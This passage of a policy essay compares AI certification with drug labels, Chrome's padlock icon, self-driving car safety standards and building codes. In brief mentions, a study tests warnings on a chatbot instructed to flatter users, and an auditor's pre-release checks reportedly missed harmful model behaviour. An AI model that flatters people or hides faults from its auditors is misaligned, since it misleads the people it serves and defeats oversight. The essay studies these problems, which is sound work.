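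In Dublin three months later, Hassabis called for a "certification process" that could change quickly and would be "proportionate with the risks as we see it", according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (2026). A process that changes quickly suits the technology, but it makes the certificates harder to interpret, because two models could hold the same certificate after passing different tests six months apart.

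The main objection is that a certificate based on a test at one point in time can be used to justify later uses that the test didn't cover. For example, a developer could pass the test in March, then cite that result in September to reassure customers who are giving a changed model new powers. The danger would be greater if passing also protected developers in court, as it would have under early versions of California's SB 813.

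Anthropic supplied evidence for this objection in September, when it acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given it no warning of the behaviour in the incidents it was assessing. A developer knows its own models well and can test them for as long as it likes, so an outside body with 30 days would probably miss some of the same problems.

Supporters of required checks can reply that without them, developers judge themselves. Scripps News notes that information about AI's risks has come mainly from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Anthropic's admission also supports this argument, because it shows that a developer can misjudge its own model even when it looks for problems.

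Both arguments can be right. Suppose ten new models are assessed before release, two of them have a serious fault, and the assessor finds only one of the two. Requiring the assessment keeps one faulty model off the market, which is a good reason to require it. But one of the nine models that pass is also faulty, so a customer who reads a pass as a guarantee will be wrong about 11% of the time.

Hassabis's plan would make the test compulsory only once it had proved reliable, and it isn't obvious how anyone would establish that. Assessors can't wait for catastrophes to see which models cause them. They could deliberately train faults into some models and count how many the test finds, but a test that finds nine out of ten planted faults might find a smaller share of the faults that arise by accident.

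METR (2026) concluded in a June progress report that assessing a company periodically is more promising than assessing a single model at release. This would partly answer the objection, because reviewers would also see updates, internal models and how the company responds to incidents. The result would be no easier for the public to interpret, because people could take a good report on the company as a measurement of the product they use, as they could with ISO/IEC 42001.

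Politicians may encourage people to interpret any new certificate broadly. The Irish Times reported that Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, said in Dublin that the Commission would make companies follow the AI Act "so that European people can trust AI models and innovations". Compliance can justify some trust, but only in what the rules cover.

Hassabis's scheme would also leave many products without a certificate. ITPro reports that it would apply only to models that reach a certain level on a set of benchmarks, and that start-ups and universities with less capable models would not have to take part. The body would not have examined such a model, perhaps because it was too weak to pose the dangers being tested for, but a customer comparing it with a certified frontier model might think it had failed.

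## Which labels and explanations reduce misreading?

A remedy for misreading has to improve what people understand or what they choose. If an employer learns that a laboratory tested her certified hiring tool only on applications in English, she should trust it less with applications in Polish and about as much as before with English ones. A notice that put her off the tool altogether would not help her, nor would a label that only reassured her. Labels that list principles of trustworthy AI can raise trust, but that doesn't show that people understand what the certifier checked.

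The best evidence that a short text can do this comes from medicines.

### Telling people what nobody knows yet

In a 2009 survey, 39% of Americans thought the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% thought it approves only drugs without serious side effects. The survey was part of a randomised trial in which Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth Medical School, asked 2,944 adults to make two choices between imaginary drugs. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) describes the design and results.

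The first choice was between two vascular disease drugs with the same side effects. The FDA had approved Questor because it reduced heart attacks and Cholestat because it lowered cholesterol. Lower cholesterol is an indirect measure and doesn't always lead to better health.

A control group chose without any explanation. A second group read that Cholestat had only been shown to lower cholesterol, and that nobody knew whether it would help patients feel better or live longer. A third group read the same explanation, plus advice to ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks.

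The second choice was between two equally effective heartburn drugs. The FDA had just approved one, Paxcid, and had approved the other, Otherdrug, eight years earlier. Schwartz and Woloshin again gave the control group no explanation. They told the second group that it takes time to establish the safety of new drugs, and advised the third group to ask for a drug with a longer track record.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Advice |
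|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Would ask for it if their doctor recommended the other drug | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |
| Thought the older heartburn drug was safer | 31% | 45% | 46% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug and thought it was safer | 26% | 41% | 40% |

The explanations reduced the share of people who made the worse choice from 41% to 29% for the first pair of drugs and from 66% to 47% for the second, a relative drop of about 29% in both cases. This is a good result for one or two sentences, but most of the people who would have chosen badly without an explanation probably still did so with one.

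Advice on what to ask for did not change people's choices. Once people knew what was uncertain, they could work out the consequence just as well without being told. A certifier could therefore state the limits of a test without telling anyone what to buy.

The explanations also helped people by describing what was still unknown about a particular drug, without covering the FDA's general standard for approval. If the same is true of AI, telling buyers what a laboratory didn't test may help them more than defining certification.

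The trial made the explanation easy to use. People read it next to the choice, it raised a doubt about only one of the two drugs, and no advertisement competed with it. Some may have taken the doubt as a hint about which drug to choose, since the share who chose the older heartburn drug rose by 19 points while the share who thought it was safer rose by only 14. The choices were also hypothetical. Even so, Schwartz told a student newspaper that she was surprised how many people still chose the new drug after reading about its risks (The Dartmouth's *Study finds drug misconceptions*). She blamed advertising and said drug companies spend $4 billion a year on it.

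Schwartz and Woloshin report in *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products* that the typical study behind a drug approval lasts 14 weeks and includes about 450 patients, too few to reliably reveal a side effect rarer than one in 150. The European Union marks drugs under additional monitoring with a black triangle, and Schwartz and Woloshin want the United States to flag new drugs for their first few years. An AI certifier could flag new versions of AI systems in the same way, although a symbol only helps people who know what it means.

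### Why Chrome replaced the padlock

For decades, web browsers showed a padlock in the address bar to certify that the connection to a website was secure, meaning that nobody else could read or alter the data in transit.

von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 US users of Chrome, the browser made by Google, where all three worked. Participants ticked everything they thought the padlock meant. Only 11% ticked connection security and nothing else. Another 59% ticked it along with other promises, such as that it was safe to enter data on the site, and 30% ticked only other promises. In the UK, Carroll, in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, reports that just 5% of adults understood the padlock.

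The 11% in Google's survey is more striking because participants had already seen the screen that opens when someone clicks the padlock, which explains that the connection is secure. For most of them, reading an accurate explanation a few minutes earlier didn't correct the broader meaning they gave the symbol.

Google had already tried to fix the problem with better design. For *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues surveyed 1,329 people about Chrome's symbols, then tested forty icons and seven short phrases on thousands more. Google redesigned the padlock in 2016, but 11% of respondents understood it in the 2021 survey.

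By then, even people who understood the padlock learned little from it. According to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), only 14% of the million most popular websites supported secure connections in 2013. Ten years later, more than 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows computers used secure connections. Nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, used them too.

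A symbol that almost every site has does little to help people tell honest sites from fraudulent ones. Suppose 1% of sites are fraudulent, and that 99% of honest sites and 95% of fraudulent ones have a secure connection, which the browser marks with a padlock. Seeing a padlock then lowers the chance of fraud only from 1% to 0.96%, while a missing padlock raises it to almost 5%. Warning users about insecure connections is therefore more informative than marking secure ones. Google announced that from September 2023 Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral settings icon and keep warning users about insecure connections.

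Removing a familiar symbol has a drawback. At the start of the survey, von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed participants an unfamiliar online shop with the padlock, a settings icon or no icon, and asked whether they would probably continue with an order. They asked again after participants had seen the screen with details about the connection. The last two columns cover only participants who had mentioned the padlock or its absence.

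| Icon in the address bar | Would continue, everyone | Would continue, before the details | Would continue, after the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% | 94% |
| Settings icon | 53% | 21% | 78% |
| No icon | 50% | 17% | 78% |

Von Zezschwitz and colleagues treat the recovery in the last column as good news and recommend making the details easier to find. The recovery does help honest shops. But people felt reassured about the seller when the details described only the connection, and a fraudulent shop could have shown the same screen.

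The survey also couldn't measure the main benefit of removing the padlock, because every participant saw the same legitimate shop. In that setting any loss of trust looks like a mistake. A fairer test would include some fraudulent shops and count how often people avoided them.

The padlock is still a strong case for withdrawing a symbol when most people misread it, redesign has failed to fix the problem and nearly every product has it. The CE marking on hiring tools could eventually meet all three conditions, since it will be compulsory for new ones in the EU from December 2027. But Chrome could drop the padlock safely because the browser detects insecure connections and warns the user. Software buyers have no equivalent check unless app stores or regulators provide one.

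### Accuracy figures

A certifier can also report a measurement instead of a pass. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market with 330 people. Each participant made ten decisions about whether a picture showed skin cancer, ten about loan applications and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, for every correct answer.

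Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones. The score was like a test that a bad product can pass because the test data differ from the data in real use.

For example, when the market has six bad systems, four good systems and two bad ones have high scores, so someone who picks a high-scoring system gets a good one 67% of the time. The last column shows how many more correct decisions, out of every ten, participants made when they could see the scores.

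| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of a good one at random | Chance with a high score | Extra correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 40% | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The scores helped people pick better systems when they used AI, which is what a certificate should do, but didn't change how often they used it. This is stronger evidence than a rise in trust would be, because participants could lose money by misreading a score.

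When nine in ten systems were bad, even a system with a high score was right only about 34% of the time on average. Erlei and colleagues expected people to get about 55% right alone, so the best strategy was to ignore the AI. Yet participants in this market delegated about a third of their decisions to it, whether or not they saw scores. An accurate score for one property can't protect buyers if most products that score well on it are bad in another way.

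In that worst market, Erlei and colleagues also showed 30 people a second score, for data quality, which let them identify the one good system with certainty. These participants got about three more decisions in ten right than people who saw no scores. They still handed only 58% of their decisions to the system, although it would almost certainly have done better than they did, and this caution meant about five fewer correct answers out of 30. Some may have preferred to decide for themselves, and a notice can inform people without changing that preference.

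### Graded labels

Grades give more detail than a pass but less than a full set of figures. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025), 102 participants rated invented smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one that graded data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. Every participant saw both graphical and text labels.

Trust rose and anxiety fell with higher grades, so participants at least understood which end of the scale was better, which a plain pass can't show. As in Pfeuffer's later study, participants rated products without a label about the same as those with the middle grade. She concludes that the labels effectively communicated the differences in security and privacy.

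Understanding the order of the grades is only a small part of understanding the label. Pfeuffer measured trust, anxiety and how much more people would pay, but not what they thought a grade covered. Someone who believed "high" meant the voice assistant gave accurate answers would have produced the same results as someone who knew it was about data.

She also found that participants trusted products more when the label used text than when it was graphical, but would pay more for a better grade when it was graphical. Both kinds of label conveyed the same three levels, so the format caused these differences. This is a reason not to choose between labels by trust alone, since that would favor the more persuasive design, which may not be the clearer one.

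### Disclosing a model's limitations

The explanations in the drug trial described gaps in the evidence. Ventura and colleagues tried something similar with their skin-lesion model and 418 British participants. Before the 15 cases, one group read about the system without seeing examples. A second group also saw examples in which the model was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the model's answer a lot.

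Whether people saw confident or unconfident examples made no difference. Learning about the limitation had a small and inconsistent effect. People who learned about it judged individual cases differently from people who saw no examples, and on some measures their judgments were either closer to the model's real performance or further from it. After the researchers accounted for people's general tendency to trust AI, the groups didn't differ in overall trust in the system.

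In Ventura and colleagues' study, the cases people saw and the introductions they read beforehand had similarly small effects on their unadjusted ratings of the model, explaining about 6% and 5% of the variation. The paper concludes that the cases mattered more. It reports that the five sets of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, and the introductions another 3%. But part of that gap arises automatically. If everyone rated the model 70 out of 100 whatever they saw, people who saw a set on which it scored 70% would look well calibrated, while those who saw a set on which it scored 50% would not.

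People also didn't get better at judging the model over the 15 cases. They had little chance to, because the researchers never told them which answers were right.

The limitation may also have been hard to act on. People can know that blurring can change an answer without knowing whether the answer on the screen is wrong. In the drug trial, the uncertainty applied to one of two options, so people could choose the other. An employer can likewise act on a limitation such as "not tested on foreign qualifications" by checking those applications herself.

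### Warnings and advice to be sceptical

Some lawmakers want chatbots to carry warnings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on 2,610 people who each discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, meaning that it treated whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified.

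One group saw no warning, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third added that this has been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings made people rate the chatbot as slightly less objective and less trustworthy (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). The warnings didn't significantly change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

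A certifier who measured only trust would have judged these warnings successful, but the people who saw them didn't clearly resist the chatbot's bias any better, even though they knew more about it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes people's considered opinion of a chatbot but not their feeling of being understood, which may be what sways them.

The warnings may still have had some influence, however. The explicit warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 for objectivity, and the data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.20. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be worthwhile, so they can't rule out a worthwhile effect. The most severe warning almost certainly didn't increase willingness to repair the conflict by a worthwhile amount, which is the firmest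 negative result.

Another approach is to tell people to check each answer. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), a study from Paderborn University in Germany, had 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online sort images into two categories, first alone and later with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was about 90% accurate at first, fell steadily to 45%, and then recovered. Half the participants read instructions to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. The other half read that the AI was good at the task but might make some errors, and that they should use its advice.

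The researchers scored how well people told the two categories apart, with zero meaning guesswork. Advice improved the score by 0.85 in the cautious group and 0.89 in the other group. The researchers describe the instruction as harmful, but the difference between the groups is so small that it is better read as no benefit. Only one of the study's four experiments favoured the instruction.

The separate results for right and wrong advice explain why scepticism didn't help:

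| Change in score | Told to be cautious | Told to use the advice |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| When the advice was wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |

The cautious group gained slightly less from good advice, and any protection against bad advice was too small to distinguish from chance. General scepticism makes people discount all advice a little, so a notice improves decisions only if it helps them recognise which advice to discount.

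Both groups knew that the AI could make errors, so the study compared a strong warning with a mild one rather than no warning. The researchers mention another experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen did reduce over-reliance, and they suggest that repetition may matter. But the banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested also stayed on screen, so constant display is not enough by itself.

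### A notice for a hiring tool

The texts that worked better gave people a specific fact they could use to make a choice. The following notice gives such facts in under 80 words, for an invented tool from an invented company, Larkfield.

> Brightwater Laboratory tested Larkfield Screener, version 3.1, on 4,000 job applications in English. Larkfield, the tool's maker, paid for the test. The tool wrongly rejected 6 in every 1,000 qualified applicants and let through 90 in every 1,000 unqualified applicants. Brightwater did not test applications in other languages or with foreign qualifications, so the error rate for these is unknown. This notice expires on 30 November 2027, or earlier if Larkfield changes the tool.

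Only some of these lines have experimental support:

| Part of the notice | Reason to include it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory tested | People apply seals to properties nobody checked | Untested |
| Who tested it and who paid | People care who did the checking, and may mistake a self-declaration for an outside check | Untested |
| Error rates | Accuracy scores led to better choices in the market run by Erlei and colleagues | Good, but from a simulation |
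| What the laboratory did not test | A sentence about what was unknown improved choices between drugs | Good for medicines, weak for AI |
| Expiry date and version | Software changes after the test | Untested |

The notice gives two error rates because one alone would be easy to game. A useless tool that let everyone through would never wrongly reject anybody.

One reason to state risks in numbers is that people interpret words for risk very differently from the experts who choose them. The European Commission once proposed describing a side effect as "common" if it affects between 1% and 10% of a drug's users, but the public generally takes the word to mean 45% to 50%. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, said that the agency's guides for patients were full of information but "remarkably nonquantitative for the most part", according to WMUK (2014).

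Schwartz and Woloshin propose a one-page "Drug Facts Box" instead, and report that consumers value and understand it. Their box for Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, shows that 76% of patients who took it had no relapse in a year, compared with 53% on a placebo. It lists the effect on disability as "Unknown". A table like this gives the benefit and the gap in the evidence equal prominence, and the hiring notice is meant to do the same.

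The line about what the laboratory didn't test needs the most careful wording. The official label for Belviq, a weight-loss drug, stated that its effect on heart disease and deaths from it "has not been established". That was accurate, but regulators had withdrawn similar drugs because they damaged the heart, and the FDA had ordered a long-term trial of Belviq to look for the same problem. Schwartz and Woloshin object that the label didn't convey how strong the uncertainty was or that it pointed toward harm. If Brightwater had reason to suspect that Larkfield's tool rejects too many people with foreign degrees, "unknown" would be too mild, and the notice should mention the suspicion.

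With 12 wrongful rejections among 2,000 qualified applicants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 10 in 1,000. The notice leaves out this range, how Brightwater chose the applications, and how many versions failed before this one passed. A careful buyer would want these details, but they belong in the full report because every extra line in the notice makes people less likely to read the rest.

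### Shortcuts and unread notices

People in the UK focus groups liked certification partly because it spared them research, and a notice that takes half a minute to read removes some of that benefit. Someone choosing between free apps on a phone may read nothing beyond the logo.

Putting the details behind a click doesn't solve this. When von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked people where they would click to learn more about the shop's security, half clicked the padlock. Among those who hadn't mentioned the padlock earlier, only 26% clicked it. These people had just been told to look for information, so ordinary shoppers are probably much less likely to click.

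A short text can do more good than a long one that corrects a larger share of its readers, because more people read it. Suppose 1,000 buyers would all choose the wrong tool without help. If 5% read a full report and it corrects half of them, it helps 25 people. If 40% notice a single sentence and it corrects 29% of them, as the sentences in the drug trial did, it helps 116. The reading rates are guesses, but the report would need more than four times as many readers to help as many people as the sentence.

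A practical label would have one sentence directly beside the logo, such as "Tested only on applications in English", with the full notice reachable in one step. The sentence should state the limit most likely to change a buyer's decision. Larkfield would have a reason to choose a limit that wouldn't put buyers off, so the laboratory should write the sentence and make its use a condition of displaying the logo.

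If a label states one limit in a single sentence, buyers could assume it is the only limit, much as readers of longer audit reports assumed that auditors had checked matters the reports didn't mention. Buyers could also take any stated limit as a sign of a bad product and buy from a competitor whose product was never tested.

An experiment could measure both problems before anybody prints the notice. Researchers would show each buyer the logo alone, the logo with one sentence, or the full notice, and ask what the laboratory had tested. They would also have each buyer choose between the certified tool and an alternative, once for applications in English and once for applications in Polish. With a good notice, fewer buyers would choose the certified tool for the Polish applications, and no fewer would choose it for the English ones. The researchers would need about 250 people in each group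 to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the drug trial's, from 59% to 71%.

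## Should the public's expectations be corrected, or the standards raised?

An employer could read in a clear notice that her hiring tool wrongly rejects 6 in every 1,000 qualified applicants, understand it, and still think that is too many. Better labeling can't resolve her complaint, because she objects to the standard itself. In Porter's terms, the gap could come from unreasonable expectations or from a deficient standard. Researchers can't tell which without finding out how safe people want AI to be. They have studied this in most detail for self-driving cars, where human drivers provide an obvious comparison.

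### How much safer than a human driver

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China to rate risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". One group rated the risks for ordinary traffic, and the other rated the same risks for a future in which cars drive themselves. From these ratings, the researchers worked out what death rate a given share of each group would accept, without asking anyone to name a safety margin.

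In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The table compares the death rates that half the participants accepted with the actual rates.

| Road deaths a year per million people | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by half, human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Accepted by half, self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual rate at the time | 85 | 188 |

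By this measure, people in both countries wanted self-driving cars to be a little over four times as safe as human-driven ones. Averaged over several levels of acceptance, the margin for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. It was smaller for injuries (4.0 and 2.4) and for property damage (3.5 in both).

The margins were similar, but South Koreans accepted a death rate more than four times as high as the Chinese participants did. The real death rate was about 8 times what half the South Koreans would accept from human drivers, and about 90 times what half the Chinese participants would accept. A regulator who treated these answers as limits would have to close the roads. The margin is better evidence, because anything that makes people understate the risk they will tolerate should affect both groups.

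In the first survey in *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 873 Americans how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. They asked another 872 the same question about a human driver for a ride-sharing company. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the accidents average drivers have. Participants' median estimate was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. Those who thought they drove more safely tended to require a safer self-driving car.

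If people demand very safe self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving, correcting that belief should lower their demands. Shariff and colleagues tested this on 1,925 people by telling half of them that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. The people told this rated themselves safer than 61% of US drivers on average, compared with 73% in the other half. They also demanded less safety from a human driver, but about as much from a self-driving car as the other half did. Across both halves, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

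Correcting a false belief doesn't necessarily reduce the demand for safety that seemed to depend on it. It may also be reasonable to demand more safety from machines than from people. A tired driver endangers the people near one car, while a software fault could affect every car in a fleet at once. Shariff and colleagues call the preference for an equally safe human "algorithm aversion", which makes it sound like an error, but a human and a machine with the same average accident rate can differ in how much harm they do on their worst day.

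### How stable the answers are

A standard needs a number, and people's answers vary a lot with the question. In Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK said in December 2024 whether they would use a self-driving vehicle at various levels of safety:

| Compared with a "competent and careful" human driver | Would use it |
|---|---|
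| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

More than half of the British participants accepted a vehicle "slightly safer" than a good driver, while only about one in nine Americans accepted one 10% safer than an average driver. The countries and years differ, but the wording probably affected the answers too. "Slightly safer" sounds like an improvement, whereas avoiding 10% of accidents draws attention to the 90% that would still happen.

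People can also misunderstand the numbers. In their second survey, Shariff and colleagues explained safety as the lifetime odds of dying in a crash, but participants answered with the percentage of US drivers the car would have to beat. These scales are different, since a driver who is safer than 80% of drivers does not have 80% fewer crashes. The researchers acknowledge that many participants in the first survey may have mixed up the two.

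Liu and colleagues checked their result by telling 120 young South Koreans that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average human driver. These participants rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.6 out of 10, the same rating that others gave an ordinary taxi. This is consistent with a safety margin of four to five times. However, people who read about a self-driving taxi that was only as safe as the average driver rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.0, so a fivefold improvement in safety raised acceptance by only about 0.6 points. A threefold improvement might have passed the same check.

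People may also misjudge how safe human drivers are when they compare self-driving cars with them. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that researchers nearly always ask how risky people find self-driving cars but rarely ask how risky they find the drivers around them. When Suraci asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023, 92% of respondents guessed too low. The average guess was 11,402, and the true figure was 29,711.

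That error can lead people to ask for more safety than they intend. Someone who believes the number of road casualties is 11,402 and wants it halved wants it cut to about 5,700, which is 81% below the real number and would require roads five times as safe. The error can't explain the margins in China and South Korea, because participants there read the road casualty statistics first.

Polls about AI in general are even harder to turn into a standard. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (2025), Gallup reported that 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Most respondents accepted some delay, but they didn't say how much or what the rules should require. These results wouldn't help a committee decide whether to allow 3 or 1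 wrongful rejections per 1,000 applicants.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has had to choose a level of safety for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make them at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles.

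The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants discussed the phrase "careful and competent" with experts, looked at casualty statistics and judged imagined road incidents. The share who thought the phrase was a reasonable benchmark for self-driving vehicles rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure.

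This is the best evidence that explaining a minimum standard can persuade people to accept it without any change to the standard. The workshops were small and not representative of the country, but the researchers traced the change in opinion to a corrected misunderstanding. Many participants first took the phrase to mean an average driver, which they thought was too low a standard, and accepted it once a graph showed them that it meant a better driver than that.

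It is less clear how much better. Some participants thought the phrase described half of all drivers, and others thought it should mean the top 5%. The researchers recommended telling people that it means "only the standard of the very best drivers". But the Department for Transport also describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for human drivers. In British law, any driver who falls below that standard commits an offence, so it can hardly describe only the very best.

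The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, is more modest. It sets the minimum at the level of careful and competent drivers, which it argues is above average because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. Any comparison with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, attentive and follow the rules. That is a sensible minimum, but it isn't what people in the workshops understood by the "golden standard" they were shown. If ministers repeat the stronger description while trying to close the existing expectation gap, they will create another.

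The gap could become apparent after the first serious crash. When the researchers described a road incident, participants rarely excused the driver and said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. The Department for Transport considers it unrealistic to expect no collisions.

Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard. The department gave three main reasons against it. Nobody has defined what "higher than careful and competent" would mean in practice. A draft United Nations regulation uses almost the same phrase, so a stricter British rule would add requirements that other countries don't have. And the extra work would delay vehicles that the department expects to save lives.

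It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, partly because British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets it. If human drivers cause one death in every 100 million miles, close to the US rate, the 3/*n* rule implies that a fleet would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse, and 1.5 billion to show that it is five times as safe. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take 6 years to reach the first figure and 30 to reach the second.

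Less severe crashes happen more often, so evidence on them builds up faster. The department cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, showing 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. That is nearly seven times as safe, which exceeds what participants in China and South Korea wanted for injuries. The result comes from one company on American roads, as the department notes, but it shows that the best products can already be far safer than a legal minimum requires. The minimum mainly affects the worst vehicle a company may put on the road.

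Industry supports the proposal. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade association techUK calls the standard "genuinely demanding". It also asks the government to publish a map showing which other rules cover matters that the principles leave out, such as hacking. Otherwise, people might conclude that nobody is protecting them from those dangers. That mistake is the opposite of reading a certificate as a guarantee, and it can happen whenever a standard is narrow and the public sees nothing else.

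Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers who represent injured people, argue in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that vehicles should have to take active steps to minimise risk. They object that the draft principles would require vehicles only to "seek to" minimise it. They accept that a stricter requirement may be too ambitious for the first vehicles, but hope for a higher standard later. Parliament must still approve the final principles.

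### Buildings that survive but can't be used

US building codes are an example of a standard that was never meant to provide what the public wants from it. For ordinary buildings, the earthquake rules mainly aim to protect the people inside. Engineers design these buildings to have at most about a 10% chance of collapsing in the most severe shaking that the design standard considers. A building can meet the code even if an earthquake damages it so badly that its owner has to demolish it.

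The building rules in Christchurch, New Zealand, had a similar aim. In the 2011 earthquake there, many modern buildings stayed standing and let people escape, but owners later demolished a large share of those in the city centre. The occupants survived but lost their homes or workplaces, and nearby businesses lost customers.

The engineers Matthew Davis and Keith Porter asked people in California and around Memphis what they wanted from new buildings (*The Public's Role in Seismic Design Provisions*, 2016). Most wanted to be able to live or work in them after a large earthquake, and said they would pay extra for that. In 2018 Congress told two federal agencies, FEMA and NIST, to have experts recommend ways to get buildings back into use sooner. The resulting 2021 report included options for designing buildings around "functional recovery", the time a building takes to regain its basic function.

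The public wanted a second target, for recovery time, which a stricter version of the existing rule would not have provided. Cutting the chance of collapse from 10% to 5% would save lives, but a building that stands could still be unusable for a year. Different buildings can also have different minimums. Codes already set stricter requirements for hospitals and fire stations, which a city needs straight after an earthquake.

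Makers of AI standards could make the same mistake by assuming that people who ask for more safety always want a lower error rate. An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects may care most about how quickly a person will review the decision. A rule that every rejected applicant can get a human review within five days might help her more than a cut in wrongful rejections from 6 per 1,000 to 4. The rule would also be easier to check, because an assessor could time the reviews.

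The comparison is limited because engineers have decades of earthquake records and a building changes little between inspections. Strengthening a finished building is also expensive, which is a reason to set a high standard before construction. Software is often cheaper to repair, so it makes more sense to start with a modest minimum and raise it, provided somebody makes sure older versions go out of use.

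Davis and Porter's survey is good evidence that the public misjudges or dislikes the code's present aim, but weaker evidence of how much people would pay to change it, because respondents didn't have to pay the extra cost they agreed to. A developer who sells a building soon after finishing it also has little reason to spend money on a recovery that will matter in thirty years.

### Who decides what is tolerable

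ISO and IEC define tolerable risk by the current values of society, but a committee has to decide what those values imply. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". The provider runs this process, so for most hiring tools the company that sells the product makes that judgement first.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt criticise the Act for equating "trustworthy" with "of acceptable risk" (*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, 2024). They reviewed research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, and concluded that the EU had a simplistic idea of trust and was overselling what its law could achieve. Trust also depends on who uses a system, for what purpose, and whether people can challenge the result. A job applicant could accept that a hiring tool rarely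 makes mistakes and still have good reason not to trust an employer who uses it to avoid reading applications.

A defender of the Act can reply that a law needs a test somebody can apply. An inspector can check a maker's records and measure error rates, but can't measure whether an employer deserves trust. The Act also requires human oversight and information for users, so it doesn't treat risk as a single number. People also remain free to distrust a legal product.

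These are good reasons to regulate risk, but not to call the result trustworthy, so Laux and his colleagues' criticism of the wording is stronger than their criticism of the method. Officials could keep every requirement in the Act and say only that a system meets the legal limits on risk. A Commission vice-president goes further when she says companies will follow the rules so that Europeans "can trust" AI, which is the kind of claim Laux and his colleagues object to.

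Leaving the limits themselves to companies and technical committees is harder to defend. Applicants bear the risk of a hiring tool, but they rarely have time to attend standards meetings. One remedy is to bring a varied group of applicants together with employers, show them what each level of accuracy would cost, and ask what they would accept.

Participants in the British workshops understood the subject and gave useful reasons, but they were discussing a phrase that Parliament had already put into law. When they asked for something more measurable, the Department for Transport chose ten principles based on behaviour, such as predicting hazards and adapting to the weather, partly because participants had described good driving that way.

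The rise in support from 38% to 73% also has two possible explanations. People may have learned what the standard meant and reached a more considered view, or they may have accepted a flattering description from the organisers. To help distinguish between these, researchers could give several groups the same facts, describe the standard to half the groups as "the best drivers" and to the other half as "sober, attentive drivers who follow the rules", and see whether they settle on similar limits. If they did, a standards committee would have much better reason to use those limits.

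### What each remedy would cost

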